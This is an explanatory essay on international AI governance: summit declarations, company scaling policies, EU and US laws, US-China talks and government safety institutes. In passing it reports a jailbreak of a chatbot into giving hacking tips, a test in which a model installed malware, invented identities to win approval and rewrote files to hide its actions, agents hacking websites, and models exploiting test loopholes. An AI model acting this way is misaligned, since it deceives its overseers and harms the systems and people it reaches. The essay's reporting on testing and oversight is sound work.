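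Anthropic (2026) also described a measurement problem that affects every framework with thresholds. Its models now pass most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can no longer argue confidently that the risk is low. But passing these tests does not show that a model would help someone in a laboratory. Anthropic supported a long trial with real laboratory work to find out, and the results were ambiguous. By the time such a study ends, more powerful models are available. The company said it had applied the stricter safeguards when it was unsure, but that its doubts made it harder to persuade other companies and governments to act.

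Companies may also be unable to put some of the planned safeguards in place on their own. Anthropic cited a report by the research institute RAND, which found that protecting model weights against the most capable states is "currently not possible" and will probably need help from national security agencies.

Anthropic's old promise was never quite as firm as it looked. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research group GovAI, traces an escape clause through the earlier versions. In 2023 the clause applied only to an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless bad actor about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version broadened it to cover any developer about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, conceded in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that it had been easy to get the impression that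 the company was binding itself "to the mast". Anthropic had benefited from that impression and, as Williams and Freund note, had not corrected it.

Critics thought Anthropic was giving up the most valuable part of the policy. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi wrote that the company was "basically giving up on hard commitments" and would now rely on arguments it found reasonable. Williams and Freund worried that a report admitting to unacceptable risk would attract much less attention than a pause, which would have been a dramatic signal that the risks were serious. They also worried that other companies might use the change as an excuse to weaken their own promises.

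Still, Williams and Freund came to view the new version of Anthropic's policy more favourably than they had at first. Under the old version, Anthropic had an incentive not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could trigger enormous costs. The new policy requires the company to report publicly on its risks every three to six months. The reports must cover some models that only its staff can use. An outside reviewer will also check about once a year whether Anthropic has followed its own procedures. Existing safeguards stayed in place. Williams and Freund preferred an honest weak promise to a strong one that the company would not keep. That seems right as far as the company's honesty is concerned, but a government that had counted on the strong promise is worse off than it thought.

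A government also has to keep up with revisions to company policies. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is dated 8 July and lists three other revisions since version 3.0 in February. An official who prepared a briefing on the policy for the New Delhi summit would have had to update it five times by 8 July, counting version 3.0.

### Honest people can still get it wrong

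All of this could have happened without bad faith by the companies. Wood thought most executives meant well, and his point about income applies to the ambiguous biology results. Suppose a test shows a model might be dangerous, and another month of testing would settle the matter, but a rival is releasing its own model next week. The people reading the result have worked on the model for a year, and their shares will be worth more if it succeeds, so they could sincerely conclude that it is probably fine.

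Many companies lack the people who might stop them. Companies in aviation or banking usually have a senior executive responsible for risk and internal auditors who check others' decisions. Stelling and colleagues found that most of the twelve frameworks did not mention such an executive, and seven did not mention internal audit. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers could not tell who at Google DeepMind could stop a release without the agreement of its top executives. They also objected that OpenAI's leadership could overrule the company's safety advisory group.

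A company may also not know how its customers use its systems. The institute's report describes an interview in which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was asked about his company's possible role in an American strike that reportedly killed around 120 children. He said he did not know how the military had used the system, but that the use did not violate the company's red lines because a human had made the final decision.

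Competition makes individual errors more dangerous even when each company is careful. Suppose that five companies each have a model that is too dangerous to release, and each has a 10% chance of wrongly judging it safe. If their errors are independent, the chance that all five judge correctly is 0.9⁵, or about 59%, which leaves a 41% chance that at least one releases its model. Philosophers call this the unilateralist's curse: the most optimistic company decides for everyone, even if all of them have good intentions. Real companies share methods and staff, so their errors are probably not independent, but that also makes it more likely that all of them miss the same danger.

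### What voluntary rules are good for

Governments had reason to start with promises. Twelve companies had frameworks within two years of the Seoul summit, while most legislatures had not begun to draft a law. The companies also had the models, the test results and most of the people who understood them. Wang and colleagues add that voluntary measures let companies try different approaches and can work across countries with very different legal systems.

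These experiments have been useful to legislators. When one company publishes a detailed threshold or pays for an outside audit, its competitors find it harder to claim that doing so is impossible. California and the EU now require developers to write frameworks much like the ones companies had invented for themselves, and New York soon will. Anthropic claims some credit for this. The claim is self-interested but plausible, because its policy came first and Williams and Freund agree that the company frameworks served as a foundation for these laws.

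Voluntary promises become a problem when governments treat them as permanent rules rather than as an experiment. The companies that signed the White House commitments in 2023 said they would follow them until regulations on the same subjects came into force. More than three years later, the United States still had no comprehensive federal law on frontier models. On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI made another set of promises, in an accord signed with Donald Trump at the White House. The accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to AP's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. Trump called it "morally binding", but no law enforces it.

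The external auditor is a real improvement on the promises made in 2023 and in Seoul, but how much it helps depends on who chooses the auditor, whether the public sees the findings, and what happens if they are bad. Stelling and colleagues point out that a company can satisfy a promise of outside audit by picking someone with too little expertise or independence.

The companies committed to less in New Delhi. They offered to share aggregated information about how people use AI and to improve the testing of models in more languages and local settings. This would help governments that want to know how AI is affecting jobs, or whether a chatbot gives farmers sensible advice in Marathi, but it doesn't oblige a company to do anything when a new model turns out to be dangerous.

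### What governments can do instead

Wood complained that people underrate what governments can achieve, and a striking example came in June 2026, when Anthropic released Fable 5, a version of its most capable model with added safeguards. Within days, according to the Future of Life Institute, the US Commerce Department used its export powers to order the company to suspend the model, citing national security. Similar restrictions later applied to an OpenAI model. Two years of summit promises had not produced anything comparable. An export order is crude because officials can use it without publishing a standard that a company could have met in advance, but it shows that a government can stop a frontier model if it wants to.

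Laws can affect companies before they are enforced. The institute's reviewers noticed that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had all published fuller frameworks as legal deadlines approached in the United States and the EU. The timing doesn't prove that the laws were the cause, since the companies might have improved their documents anyway. But the passing of the Seoul deadline had no such effect on the companies that missed it.

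| Rule | Who must follow it | Outside check | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul commitments, 2024 | Companies that signed | None required | None |
| White House accord, 2026 | Six companies that signed | External auditor | None |
| California's SB 53 | Large frontier developers | State attorney general | Up to $1 million per violation |
| EU AI Act | Developers of general-purpose models offered in the EU | European Commission | Up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

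The Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules for general-purpose models since August 2026. It can demand documents, test a model itself, and require a company to restrict a model or take it off the market. The strictest rules apply to developers of models that pose what the Act calls systemic risk. These developers can show that they comply by signing a code of practice, which requires them to send the Commission's AI Office a framework that meets set criteria. The Commission could fine a company with $20 billion in annual turnover up to $600 million, which is 600 times California's maximum for one violation.

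California's SB 53 makes voluntary promises binding but leaves much of the problem in place. A large developer must publish a framework, and the state can fine it for breaking its own rules. Stelling and colleagues note that it is legally unclear what would count as a violation. The law also gives companies a reason to write vaguely, because a court would recognise a broken promise to stop at a particular test score but probably not a broken promise to respond "as appropriate". Fines for breaking promises work best if the law also specifies what the promises must contain.

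New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, will require frameworks too. Regulators will still need expertise under all of these laws. A regulator will face the same ambiguous biology tests as Anthropic did, with fewer specialists and less access to the model, and it may also be wrong. But unlike a company, it doesn't lose customers by asking for another month of testing. It can also ask every developer in its market for the same month, which addresses Anthropic's objection to pausing alone.

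The EU's AI Act can also apply to companies that ignored their promises. Mistral had still not published a full framework at least seventeen months after the Seoul deadline, and the main consequence was poor ratings from two nonprofits. If Mistral offers a model in the EU that the Act classes as a systemic risk, it will have to tell the Commission how it manages that risk, and the Commission can fine it if it doesn't.

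## Which countries must take part, and what happens when they do not?

The European Commission can fine Mistral because Mistral sells its models in the EU, but it has no such power over a model that a company builds and uses only in California or Hangzhou. A government with power over that company has to act, so the value of an international agreement depends heavily on which countries join it.

Wood listed weak global engagement among his failure modes. Global engagement has two aims. One is to bind the few governments whose companies build frontier models, and the other is to give a say to the many countries that will be affected by those models but build none. The United States and China matter far more than other countries for the first aim. In CNA's *US-China AI race*, the policy analyst Paul Triolo puts American and Chinese companies far ahead of everyone else.

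An agreement could achieve one aim without the other. If the United States and China required the same tests before every release, they would cover almost all frontier models, but Kenya would have had no part in choosing the tests. A principle endorsed by 170 governments at the United Nations would give Kenya a say, but developers might not change what they do.

### Small groups and universal forums

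Small groups can agree on detail more easily than large ones. If each of n governments independently has a one-in-twenty chance of objecting to a clause, and a single objection is enough to remove it, the clause survives with probability 0.95ⁿ.

| Governments in the room | Chance that the clause survives |
|---|---|
| 2 | 90% |
| 10 | 60% |
| 28 | 24% |
| 88 | 1% |
| 170 | 0.02% |

Governments negotiate in blocs and accept clauses they dislike in return for ones they want, which improves the odds of agreement at large meetings. Rivalry between two governments lowers those odds, because either one is likely to object to anything that helps the other. Still, a host who wants a strict clause has a reason to invite fewer countries.

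Britain used both a large and a small group at Bletchley. The whole summit agreed to the declaration, and a smaller group discussed testing with companies. The smaller group consisted of Australia, Britain, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the United States and the EU. These ten countries and the EU also signed the leaders' declaration in Seoul. They are rich, on good terms with one another, and could discuss access to unreleased models without a rival present.

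The 27 ministers in Seoul were more specific about severe dangers than the ten leaders, so group size does not explain everything. The ministers' subject was narrower, and their officials had probably spent longer on it.

The case for a universal forum is mostly about legitimacy. A government that had no part in writing a rule has less reason to enforce it, and may suspect that the rule was written to suit other countries' companies. That suspicion will sometimes be right, because only the richest developers could afford some kinds of safety testing, and a rule requiring those tests would also protect them from competitors in poorer countries.

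### Who came and who signed

| Meeting | Who took part | Who signed | China | United States | Britain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | All of them | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Seoul leaders, 2024 | Ten countries and the EU, by video | All of them | No | Yes | Yes |
| Seoul ministers, 2024 | Fewer delegations than at Bletchley, some by video | 27 countries and the EU | No | Yes | Yes |
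| Paris, 2025 | People from over 100 countries | 58 countries, the EU and the African Union | Yes | No | No |
| New Delhi, 2026 | Over 100 countries in the working groups; 20 world leaders and 45 ministerial delegations at the summit | 88 countries and organisations, later 91 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Countries that decline to attend a summit may still sign its statements. Before the Seoul summit, Canada and the Netherlands said they would not send representatives, according to Fast Company Middle East's *The global AI safety movement is already dead*. Both still signed the ministers' statement, and Canada also signed the leaders' text. Governments and companies made their most specific promises at that meeting, although the article took the short guest list as a sign that the movement was dying.

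Inviting China to Bletchley was controversial in Britain. Sunak argued that no serious AI strategy could leave out any of the leading AI powers. China came but was not in the smaller group that discussed testing. Oliver Dowden, the deputy prime minister, had said that some sessions were for like-minded countries and might not be suitable for China.

Six months later, China did not sign the Seoul ministers' statement. Neither did Brazil or Ireland, which had also signed at Bletchley. China's reasons are hard to establish. It may have objected to the detail, or seen little point in endorsing the work of a group that had already excluded it from the talks on testing. Without China, the ministers' planned risk thresholds would not have covered one of the two countries that mattered most.

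China signed the summit declaration in Paris, but the United States and Britain refused. A British government spokesperson said Britain agreed with much of the declaration but found that it lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not adequately address the harder questions of national security. Britain signed separate agreements there on sustainability and cybersecurity. The prime minister's office denied that Britain was following Washington and said it did not know why the United States had refused.

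Vance's speech is the best guide to the American reasons for not signing. He warned that excessive regulation could kill a young industry, and he told other governments not to tie themselves to authoritarian states by buying their technology. Britain declined for nearly the opposite reason, since it wanted more in the text about security threats, while the United States wanted fewer restraints on its companies. If the French drafters had strengthened the passages on danger to satisfy Britain, they would have made the text even less attractive to the United States.

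Both signed in New Delhi a year later, as did China, Russia and Iran. The counts of 88 and 91 signatories include international organisations as well as countries. The higher count came later, which suggests that three more signatories joined after the summit closed, as New Zealand had done with the Bletchley Declaration. At most 65 delegations included a leader or a minister, so at least a few governments must have endorsed the New Delhi text without sending either.

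The New Delhi summit's text had the most signatories of the four, including both AI powers, the United States and China, but it did not mention risk. Their signatures are therefore a poor test of whether a summit has bound them to anything.

### The countries that had no say

Britain said it was inviting only "a small number of countries" to the Bletchley summit. Sebastián Lehuedé, a Cambridge researcher on governance and human rights, concluded that representation had never been a goal. He contrasted the summit with the Global AI Governance Initiative that China had just launched, which encouraged developing countries to take part.

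Lehuedé spoke to residents of Cerrillos, a working-class district of Santiago, Chile. They were fighting a planned Google data centre that was expected to use 169 litres of water a second during a severe drought. Frontier AI causes this kind of harm long before anybody loses control of it, and the people affected rarely have a say in the decisions.

His criticism is fair about who set the agenda, but less fair about who attended. Chile attended the Bletchley summit and signed the declaration, as did Brazil, Kenya, Nigeria, Rwanda, Indonesia and the Philippines. Their presence did not help Cerrillos because data centres were not on the agenda, and attending is much less useful to a country that cannot add a topic.

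The United Nations tried to correct this with the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. The General Assembly had ordered it, and every government had an equal seat. 170 countries took part, according to *We co-led the UN's dialogue on safe and secure AI* (2026), by Paula Bogantes Zamora, a Costa Rican minister, and Rebecca Finlay, head of the nonprofit Partnership on AI. At the opening, UN secretary-general António Guterres said that most countries "have had no say in decisions that will shape their futures" (Geo News, *UN chief says world must not let AI 'vibe-code' humanity's future*, 2026).

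Guterres also said that 111 of the participating countries had never before joined a debate on AI, but he was probably counting only some kinds of debate. His figure leaves just 59 countries with experience. More than 100 had taken part in the working groups for New Delhi, and at least 77 or so of those must also have been in Geneva, because only about 23 of the UN's 193 members were absent. Geneva was still the first chance for dozens of small states to speak on the subject as equals.

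The forum's organisers had collected over 1,500 written submissions since January. According to IT-Online's *UN calls for safe and inclusive AI that benefits all* (2026), governments were the only group to put capacity-building first, meaning help with skills, data and computing power. Most other groups put safety first. A forum that gives every government an equal voice will therefore tend to spend its time on access to AI, as the New Delhi summit did, unless somebody reserves time for frontier risks.

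Training engineers would also help these governments with safety, because a ministry without engineers can't check a developer's safety claims. Guterres combined the two aims in his speech, proposing a global fund for AI skills and computing power and calling for common methods to evaluate risks and a pledge that companies would prove systems safe before children used them.

The Dialogue did not produce binding rules. Xinhua's *Global conference calls for building inclusive, beneficial AI governance system* (2026) lists calls for adaptive governance, smaller digital divides and a move from "abstract ethics to concrete implementation". Participants also received a UN scientific panel's first report, which 40 independent experts had completed in three months.

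Bogantes Zamora and Finlay were more specific in September. They wanted independent testers to check new systems against agreed thresholds before release, and developers to report incidents afterwards. They complained that the scientists and diplomats were working on separate tracks, and asked for a formal link between them before the following May. They also asked for a trust fund like the one that pays for poorer countries to take part in the UN's climate science panel. An equal seat does little for a government that can't afford to travel or has nobody who can follow a discussion of model testing. As leaders of the safety track, Bogantes Zamora and Finlay have an interest in calling Geneva a success, but they were candid about what was missing.

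### Washington and Beijing in 2026

The United States and China spent the summer building rival AI groups. The United States had launched Pax Silica in December 2025 to secure supplies of minerals, chips, energy and other inputs for AI. In late June it added ten partners, including the EU, Germany and the Netherlands. China founded the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in Shanghai in July to work on standards, regulation and help for developing countries.

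AI Central's *Tug-of-War* counts 24 members in Pax Silica and 29 in WAICO. Asia Times (2026) reported that China had formed partnerships in Shanghai with 28 nations, so the count of 29 may include China itself. The two groups deal with different matters, so a country could join both without contradiction, but only Kazakhstan has done so.

Guterres, who opened the Shanghai conference where China presented its plans, said there that AI "cannot be governed by a handful of countries or companies" (Berker, 2026, *UN chief urges inclusive global governance for AI*). That message suited China, which presents itself as the champion of countries that others left out. Trump has said he opposes "any form of globalist regulation", and American officials prefer to offer partners American technology. In July they began a programme under Pax Silica that gives Southeast Asian governments money and technical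 support to use that technology in public services. Other countries will hear more from Beijing about having a say in the rules, but they still need Washington if they want the best models.

The two governments had also begun talks. Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, discussed AI in Beijing in May, and China's foreign ministry then confirmed that the two countries would hold a formal dialogue (South China Morning Post, 2026). On 20 September, American officials in New York proposed a way for each side to notify the other of serious AI incidents.

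Expectations were low before Xi's visit to Washington. David Sacks, one of Trump's main AI advisers, said China had already rejected a slower pace and that its promises on AI, unlike Soviet promises in the Cold War, could not be checked. "We don't have trust and we can't verify," he said in a television interview quoted in the Associated Press' *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation* (2026). Samm Sacks, a China specialist at Johns Hopkins University, thought a formal agreement was nearly impossible but also unnecessary, and that the two presidents only had to acknowledge that AI endangered both countries.

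The United States and China agreed on a dialogue about AI's risks and benefits and on "a bilateral communication channel" for incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) compares the two governments' texts, which match closely. The White House used "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI, where Beijing used "AI", and promised the next exchange "by November" where Beijing promised it "in November". The presidents also agreed to speed up work on crisis communication between their armed forces, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

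Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, imagined a situation in which the channel would help: American AI agents get into sensitive Chinese infrastructure, or Chinese agents get into American infrastructure. Without a channel, neither government has a clear way to assure the other that this was an accident and not an attack. The example was plausible because OpenAI had by then admitted that its agents had hacked into several websites.

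Rivals can also believe this promise. Neither side gains from a war that starts by mistake, so each has a reason to report its own accidents truthfully. David Sacks's objection about verification therefore has little force here, but it has much more against a slowdown. In a September essay, Amodei called for the industry to pace its development, but he combined this with tighter export controls that would preserve the democracies' lead. Beijing dismissed the essay as fearmongering. According to a Brussels Times column, *The seemingly irrelevant Xi-Trump summit points to an increasingly relevant N-2 problem* (2026), China is narrowing the gap in models and adding electricity supply faster than the United States. A limit on development agreed now would keep China behind the United States.

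Progress since September has been modest. The promised channel would connect two governments for a stated purpose, but in mid-November the investor Stephen Wu was still asking what would count as an "incident" and who would be at each end. In early November, Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November for about an hour. The next day Bessent announced a different result, saying the presidents had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. In Xinhua's vaguer account, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Xi urged both countries to "ensure that AI remains under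 human control".

VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* points out that the understanding did not appear in any written statement after the talks. Joe Biden and Xi had made a narrower agreement in 2024, that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons, and both governments included it in their published accounts. The Shenzhen understanding covers far more and is much easier to deny. The word "involved" could describe an officer who studies a target for an hour or one who approves a machine's list without reading it. Kitsch Liao, a China analyst at the Atlantic Council, welcomed the idea but warned that commanders under pressure would come to rely on the machine unless someone defined which decisions must stay with people.

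Trade may help or harm these talks. According to an analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai, diplomats and science officials led the first round of American and Chinese talks on AI, but trade negotiators now mostly coordinate the talks. These negotiators meet often, which keeps the two governments in contact. But they also negotiate over tariffs and chips, and on 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced AI chips. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reports that the current trade truce runs only until 10 January 2027. If it breaks down, the talks on AI incidents could stop when the two governments trust each other least.

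### Acting without one of the two

Other governments cannot delay action until Washington and Beijing settle their differences. They have some influence over American and Chinese developers even when Washington and Beijing do not take part in a summit.

Access to their markets gives other countries the most leverage over American AI developers. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the EU's code of practice in 2025 because they wanted to sell in Europe, even though the American government was complaining loudly about European regulation at the time. Meta refused to sign, but the AI Act still applies to it. The threat of losing access works for a market of about 450 million people, but much less well for Chile, unless Chile acts together with its neighbours. A developer can also keep its most dangerous model out of Europe and go on using it internally. Such a model can still cause damage, as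 OpenAI's agents did during the company's own training and tests.

A rule that covers only one country's models also gives customers a reason to try another country's. The US export order against Anthropic in June 2026 cut off non-American users for about 18 days, and at least one company, Lindy, moved everything to DeepSeek during the ban. AI Central reports that Chinese models' share of the text that US firms processed through OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, rose from about 11% before February to over 30%, with a peak of 46%. Price explains part of this increase, since the Chinese models cost 60–90% less, and OpenRouter is only one marketplace.

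Shared testing can go ahead without full cooperation from the United States and China. Chinese developers publish the weights of many of their models, so a laboratory in Singapore or London can download and test them without the Chinese government's permission. The American government's testing centre did this with DeepSeek's models in 2025. But this testing happens only after the model is public, when no one can recall it. American companies mostly keep their weights private, so laboratories can test their models before release, but only if the company agrees.

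Pressure on companies without any government behind it has done least, as Zhipu's missing safety framework illustrates.

A rough calculation illustrates how much a partial agreement could achieve. In the earlier example, five companies each had a 10% chance of wrongly releasing a dangerous model, which gave a 41% chance that at least one would do so. Suppose three of them join an agreement whose tests cut their error rate to 1%. The chance that nobody releases a dangerous model becomes 0.99³ × 0.9², or about 79%, so the risk falls by about half, from 41% to 21%. The two companies outside the agreement account for a risk of 19% on their own, so making the other three even safer would barely reduce the total. If all five joined, the risk would fall to about 5%.

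An agreement without the United States or China can be well worth having, provided its members keep trying to bring in the missing power. It helps less if those outside it use their freedom to develop AI faster, or if only the leading company can create the danger and that company is outside the agreement.

The September agreement has the opposite problem, because it includes only the two powers. The Brussels Times column complained that Europe and the rest of the world were not part of the conversation. One of the websites that OpenAI's agents hacked was an Australian government data portal, and a channel between Washington and Beijing would not have warned Australian officials. The two governments would lose little by letting others receive incident notices, since a warning that an agent has escaped need not reveal how its developer built it.

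## What have the summits achieved?

The strongest case for the AI summit series is that it led governments to support people who study and test frontier models year-round. In January 2025, Velasco and colleagues argued that Bletchley and Seoul had filled a gap, because no other international forum dealt specifically with the most capable AI systems. They also thought regular meetings gave everyone deadlines, and that the involvement of heads of state strengthened the safety teams inside AI companies.

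The memo is well informed, partly because people who had organised the summits took part in a workshop for it, but it is not neutral. One author, Yoshua Bengio, was leading the scientific report that the memo lists among the achievements, and another, Henry de Zoete, is now a director of Britain's AI Security Institute.

To test their case, we have to estimate what would have happened without the summits. It helps to know whether the work had started before a summit and whether anyone did something similar without one.

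### A shared scientific assessment

The Bletchley summit mandated the International AI Safety Report, and Britain, as host, commissioned Bengio to lead it. According to the UK government's *International AI Safety Report* (2025), the participating countries agreed that Britain would provide the secretariat until they found a permanent international home. The British institute was still providing it in February 2026, together with Bengio's research institute in Montreal.

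An interim version of the International AI Safety Report appeared in May 2024, the first full edition in January 2025 and the second in February 2026, each shortly before a summit.

More than 30 people wrote the second International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). Outside specialists read the early drafts. The writers then sent a combined draft to a panel of government nominees, a group of senior scientists, and reviewers from civil society and from companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. They considered the comments but kept full control of the text, so no government could remove a finding it disliked. They also made no policy recommendations, which probably made it easier for governments with very different policies to take part.

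The panel's members came from 29 countries, including China, India and Kenya, and from the EU, the UN and the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. The United States was not one of the 29, although American companies supplied reviewers.

The International AI Safety Report 2026 says it is plausible that AI progress up to 2030 could slow because of shortages of data or energy, continue at its recent rate, or accelerate dramatically if AI began to speed up AI research. Officials need this range of speeds for planning, and no summit declaration has provided one.

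The International AI Safety Report also describes an "evidence dilemma". If governments act too early, they may lock in measures that don't work, but waiting for proof may leave people exposed to serious harm. The evidence is also getting harder to collect, because more models can now distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests.

Even a yearly report goes out of date quickly. The second edition estimated that AI agents could reliably complete some tasks that take a programmer about half an hour. Claude Opus 4.6, released the same month, could complete tasks that take about an hour with 80% reliability.

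There is less evidence that governments have used the report. Panel members are supposed to promote its findings at home, according to the UK government's *International AI Safety Report* membership list, and the Australian government has published a summary. The British and Indian ministers responsible for AI wrote forewords to the second edition. India's minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, called safety and security "critical priorities" and mentioned thresholds for dangerous capabilities as a practical approach. Yet the declaration adopted at his government's summit later that month did not mention safety. The organisers of the earlier French summit had left the first edition to a side event.

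None of these examples shows that the report changed a government's decision. Such influence is hard to detect, since officials who read a chapter before drafting a rule rarely mention it. But there is no clear example of a government citing the report as its reason for taking a step that required sacrifice, though one might expect at least one after three versions.

The link between Bletchley and the report's existence is much clearer. Scientists could have reviewed the research without a summit, but they could not have appointed official representatives from 29 countries. The nearest substitute is the UN's scientific panel. Diplomats had only a first draft of its mandate in March 2025, according to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025). The panel's first report was ready for the Geneva dialogue in July 2026, 26 months after Bengio's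 interim version. In September, the panel presented another report, on AI agents and loss of control, according to Hindustan Times' *UN panel raises questions about the way AI models are currently trained*.

Without Bletchley, governments would therefore probably still have received a joint assessment, but about two years later. Even if the length of tasks that AI can complete doubles only every seven months, it grows 13-fold in 26 months. The delay might have been longer, because Bengio, who co-chairs the UN panel, could draw on his experience with the earlier report.

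### Britain's institute

Wood thought that people underrate what governments can do, and Britain's AI Security Institute is evidence for his view. It reports having more than 100 technical staff, £66 million a year, and access to leading models before their release. The comparable American body gets about $10 million a year, according to Mint's *AI oversight*.

Some of the institute's staff attack a model's safeguards to see whether it will help with something dangerous. According to The Indian Express' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, they got OpenAI's newest chatbot to give hacking tips after about six hours, and the institute has found major safety gaps in every leading model it has tested.

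Other tests examine what a model does when nobody has told it to misbehave. In one exercise, Anthropic's Mythos tried to install malicious software, invented identities to persuade people to approve its actions, and rewrote files to hide what it had done. The researchers stopped it after about an hour, according to Eastern Eye's *UK AI Security Institute Exposes the Most Dangerous Behaviours*.

In July 2026 the institute warned that cheap tests may understate a model's ability to carry out cyber attacks, because the results depend on how much computing power the testers use. MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026) quotes the institute's conclusion that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive". A government that underfunds its institute may therefore get reassuring results about a dangerous model.

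These tests are useful only if somebody acts on the results. The institute's testers say that companies try to fix the flaws and report back, and the companies' own documents provide some support for this. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* found that OpenAI's report on GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's report on Mythos and Fable both list several vulnerabilities that the British institute discovered. These reports are better evidence than the institute's own account, because companies have little reason to exaggerate how many flaws outsiders found in their products. They show that government testers influenced work on new models, which no summit declaration could do by itself.

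However, the institute cannot approve or ban models and has no legal power to demand access to them. In September 2026, the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from Britain until American agencies had reviewed them. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* reports that Anthropic did not give the institute Mythos 5.1, although OpenAI had let it test GPT-6 Astra before release.

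*Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) reports that access returned after 17 days. In October, Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said the institute was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. But he admitted that a country that relies on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". Two months earlier, he had said in an interview that the government would consider making pre-release tests compulsory if necessary (relayed in ITPro's *Reports*).

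Britain would probably have had an institute of this kind without the summit, because the institute grew out of a taskforce on frontier AI that the government had set up earlier in 2023. The summit probably did more to secure access to models, because companies promised it in front of ten governments and the EU. Even so, most of those companies were slow to provide it. By 2026, the companies had a reason to cooperate apart from their promise, since skilled testers would find flaws in their models for free.

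Recent events explain the institute's newest funding better than any summit does. In October 2026, the British government promised the institute another £120 million. The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reports that the pledge came two days after governments and companies shut down websites because AI models had found critical flaws in PHP, a widely used programming language.

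### Institutes elsewhere and their network

The US Commerce Department announced an AI safety institute in the same month as the Bletchley summit. Cavanaugh and Camilleri count ten countries besides Britain that have set up similar bodies, often with British help. China and India have such institutes, but neither belonged to the international network at its launch.

That network grew out of the summit series. The mission statement of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024), issued in San Francisco on 21 November 2024, says that the members are building on the statement of intent from Seoul six months earlier. The ten members were Australia, Britain, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United States and the European Commission. In a first joint exercise that year, American, British and Singaporean experts tested the same Meta model and compared their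 results.

The members met in San Diego in December 2025 and renamed the group the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* described the new name as a return to the group's long-term priorities. Britain became the network's coordinator. UKTN's *AI Safety Institutes rebrand to focus on scientific measurements* (2025) listed the same ten members.

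The loss of the word "safety" fits the wider political trend, but the technical work continued. The members later met in Seoul and published shared advice on how to evaluate models, according to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement*.

The network has not yet made its members' results fully comparable. In January 2026, 14 months after the launch, Raconteur's *Inside the UK's AI Security Institute* reported that institutes still used different methods and that OpenAI and Anthropic had objected to the differences between the British and American tests. Shared testing software may help more than a formal agreement. Cavanaugh and Camilleri report that several national institutes, including the American one, already use Inspect, the British institute's free testing software.

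Membership of the network also does little to help an institute whose own government ignores it. Transformer reported that the White House removed the American institute's new head after four days and, in June 2026, stopped the institute from publishing its model assessments. Its staff kept testing, but their results seem to have had little influence on the government's decision to order Anthropic to suspend Fable. The United States therefore has an institute in the network and most of the world's best models, but the connection between the two is weak.

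### How much did the summits cause?

| Result | Before the summit | What the summit probably added | Strength of the inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| International AI Safety Report | No equivalent with government nominees | A commission, a panel from 29 countries, and a start about two years earlier | Strong |
| Changes in policy because of the report | – | Unknown | Weak |
| Britain's institute | A government taskforce | A deadline and publicity | Weak |
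| Access to models before release | Little formal access | A public promise by companies | Moderate |
| Network of institutes | A few institutes, no network | A joint statement of intent and a list of likely partners | Fairly strong |
| Company safety frameworks | Frameworks at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind | A deadline for the other companies | Weak for these three, moderate for latecomers |

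The inference is strongest for the report and the network because each needed several governments to act together, and a summit is a natural place for that. A single government could found an institute on its own. The evidence for the network is not conclusive, since safety institutes would have had good reasons to cooperate anyway, and the British and American institutes have a separate agreement. But without the summits, those two might well have cooperated only with each other and not with Kenya or South Korea.

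Companies such as Naver and G42, which had no framework before the Seoul summit, published one afterwards. This is moderately good evidence that the promise made at Seoul mattered, and it is more informative than the frameworks of companies that already had one. The evidence is not stronger because the EU was preparing rules that would have given many companies a reason to write a framework anyway.

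The summits made useful work happen sooner and in more countries, though much of it would probably have happened eventually. An earlier start is valuable when each generation of models arrives within months of the last. It is much harder to show that the summits made a catastrophe less likely. The institutes have found many flaws, but we don't know whether companies would have found them themselves or how many dangerous ones the institutes missed.

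### Why most of the work happened between meetings

Companies do not time model releases around summits. Anthropic announced Mythos in April 2026, about two months after the New Delhi summit and 14 months before the one in Geneva. The British institute published its findings six days later because it already had staff, computers and a working relationship with the company. Ministers could not have done this work even if they had been meeting that week.

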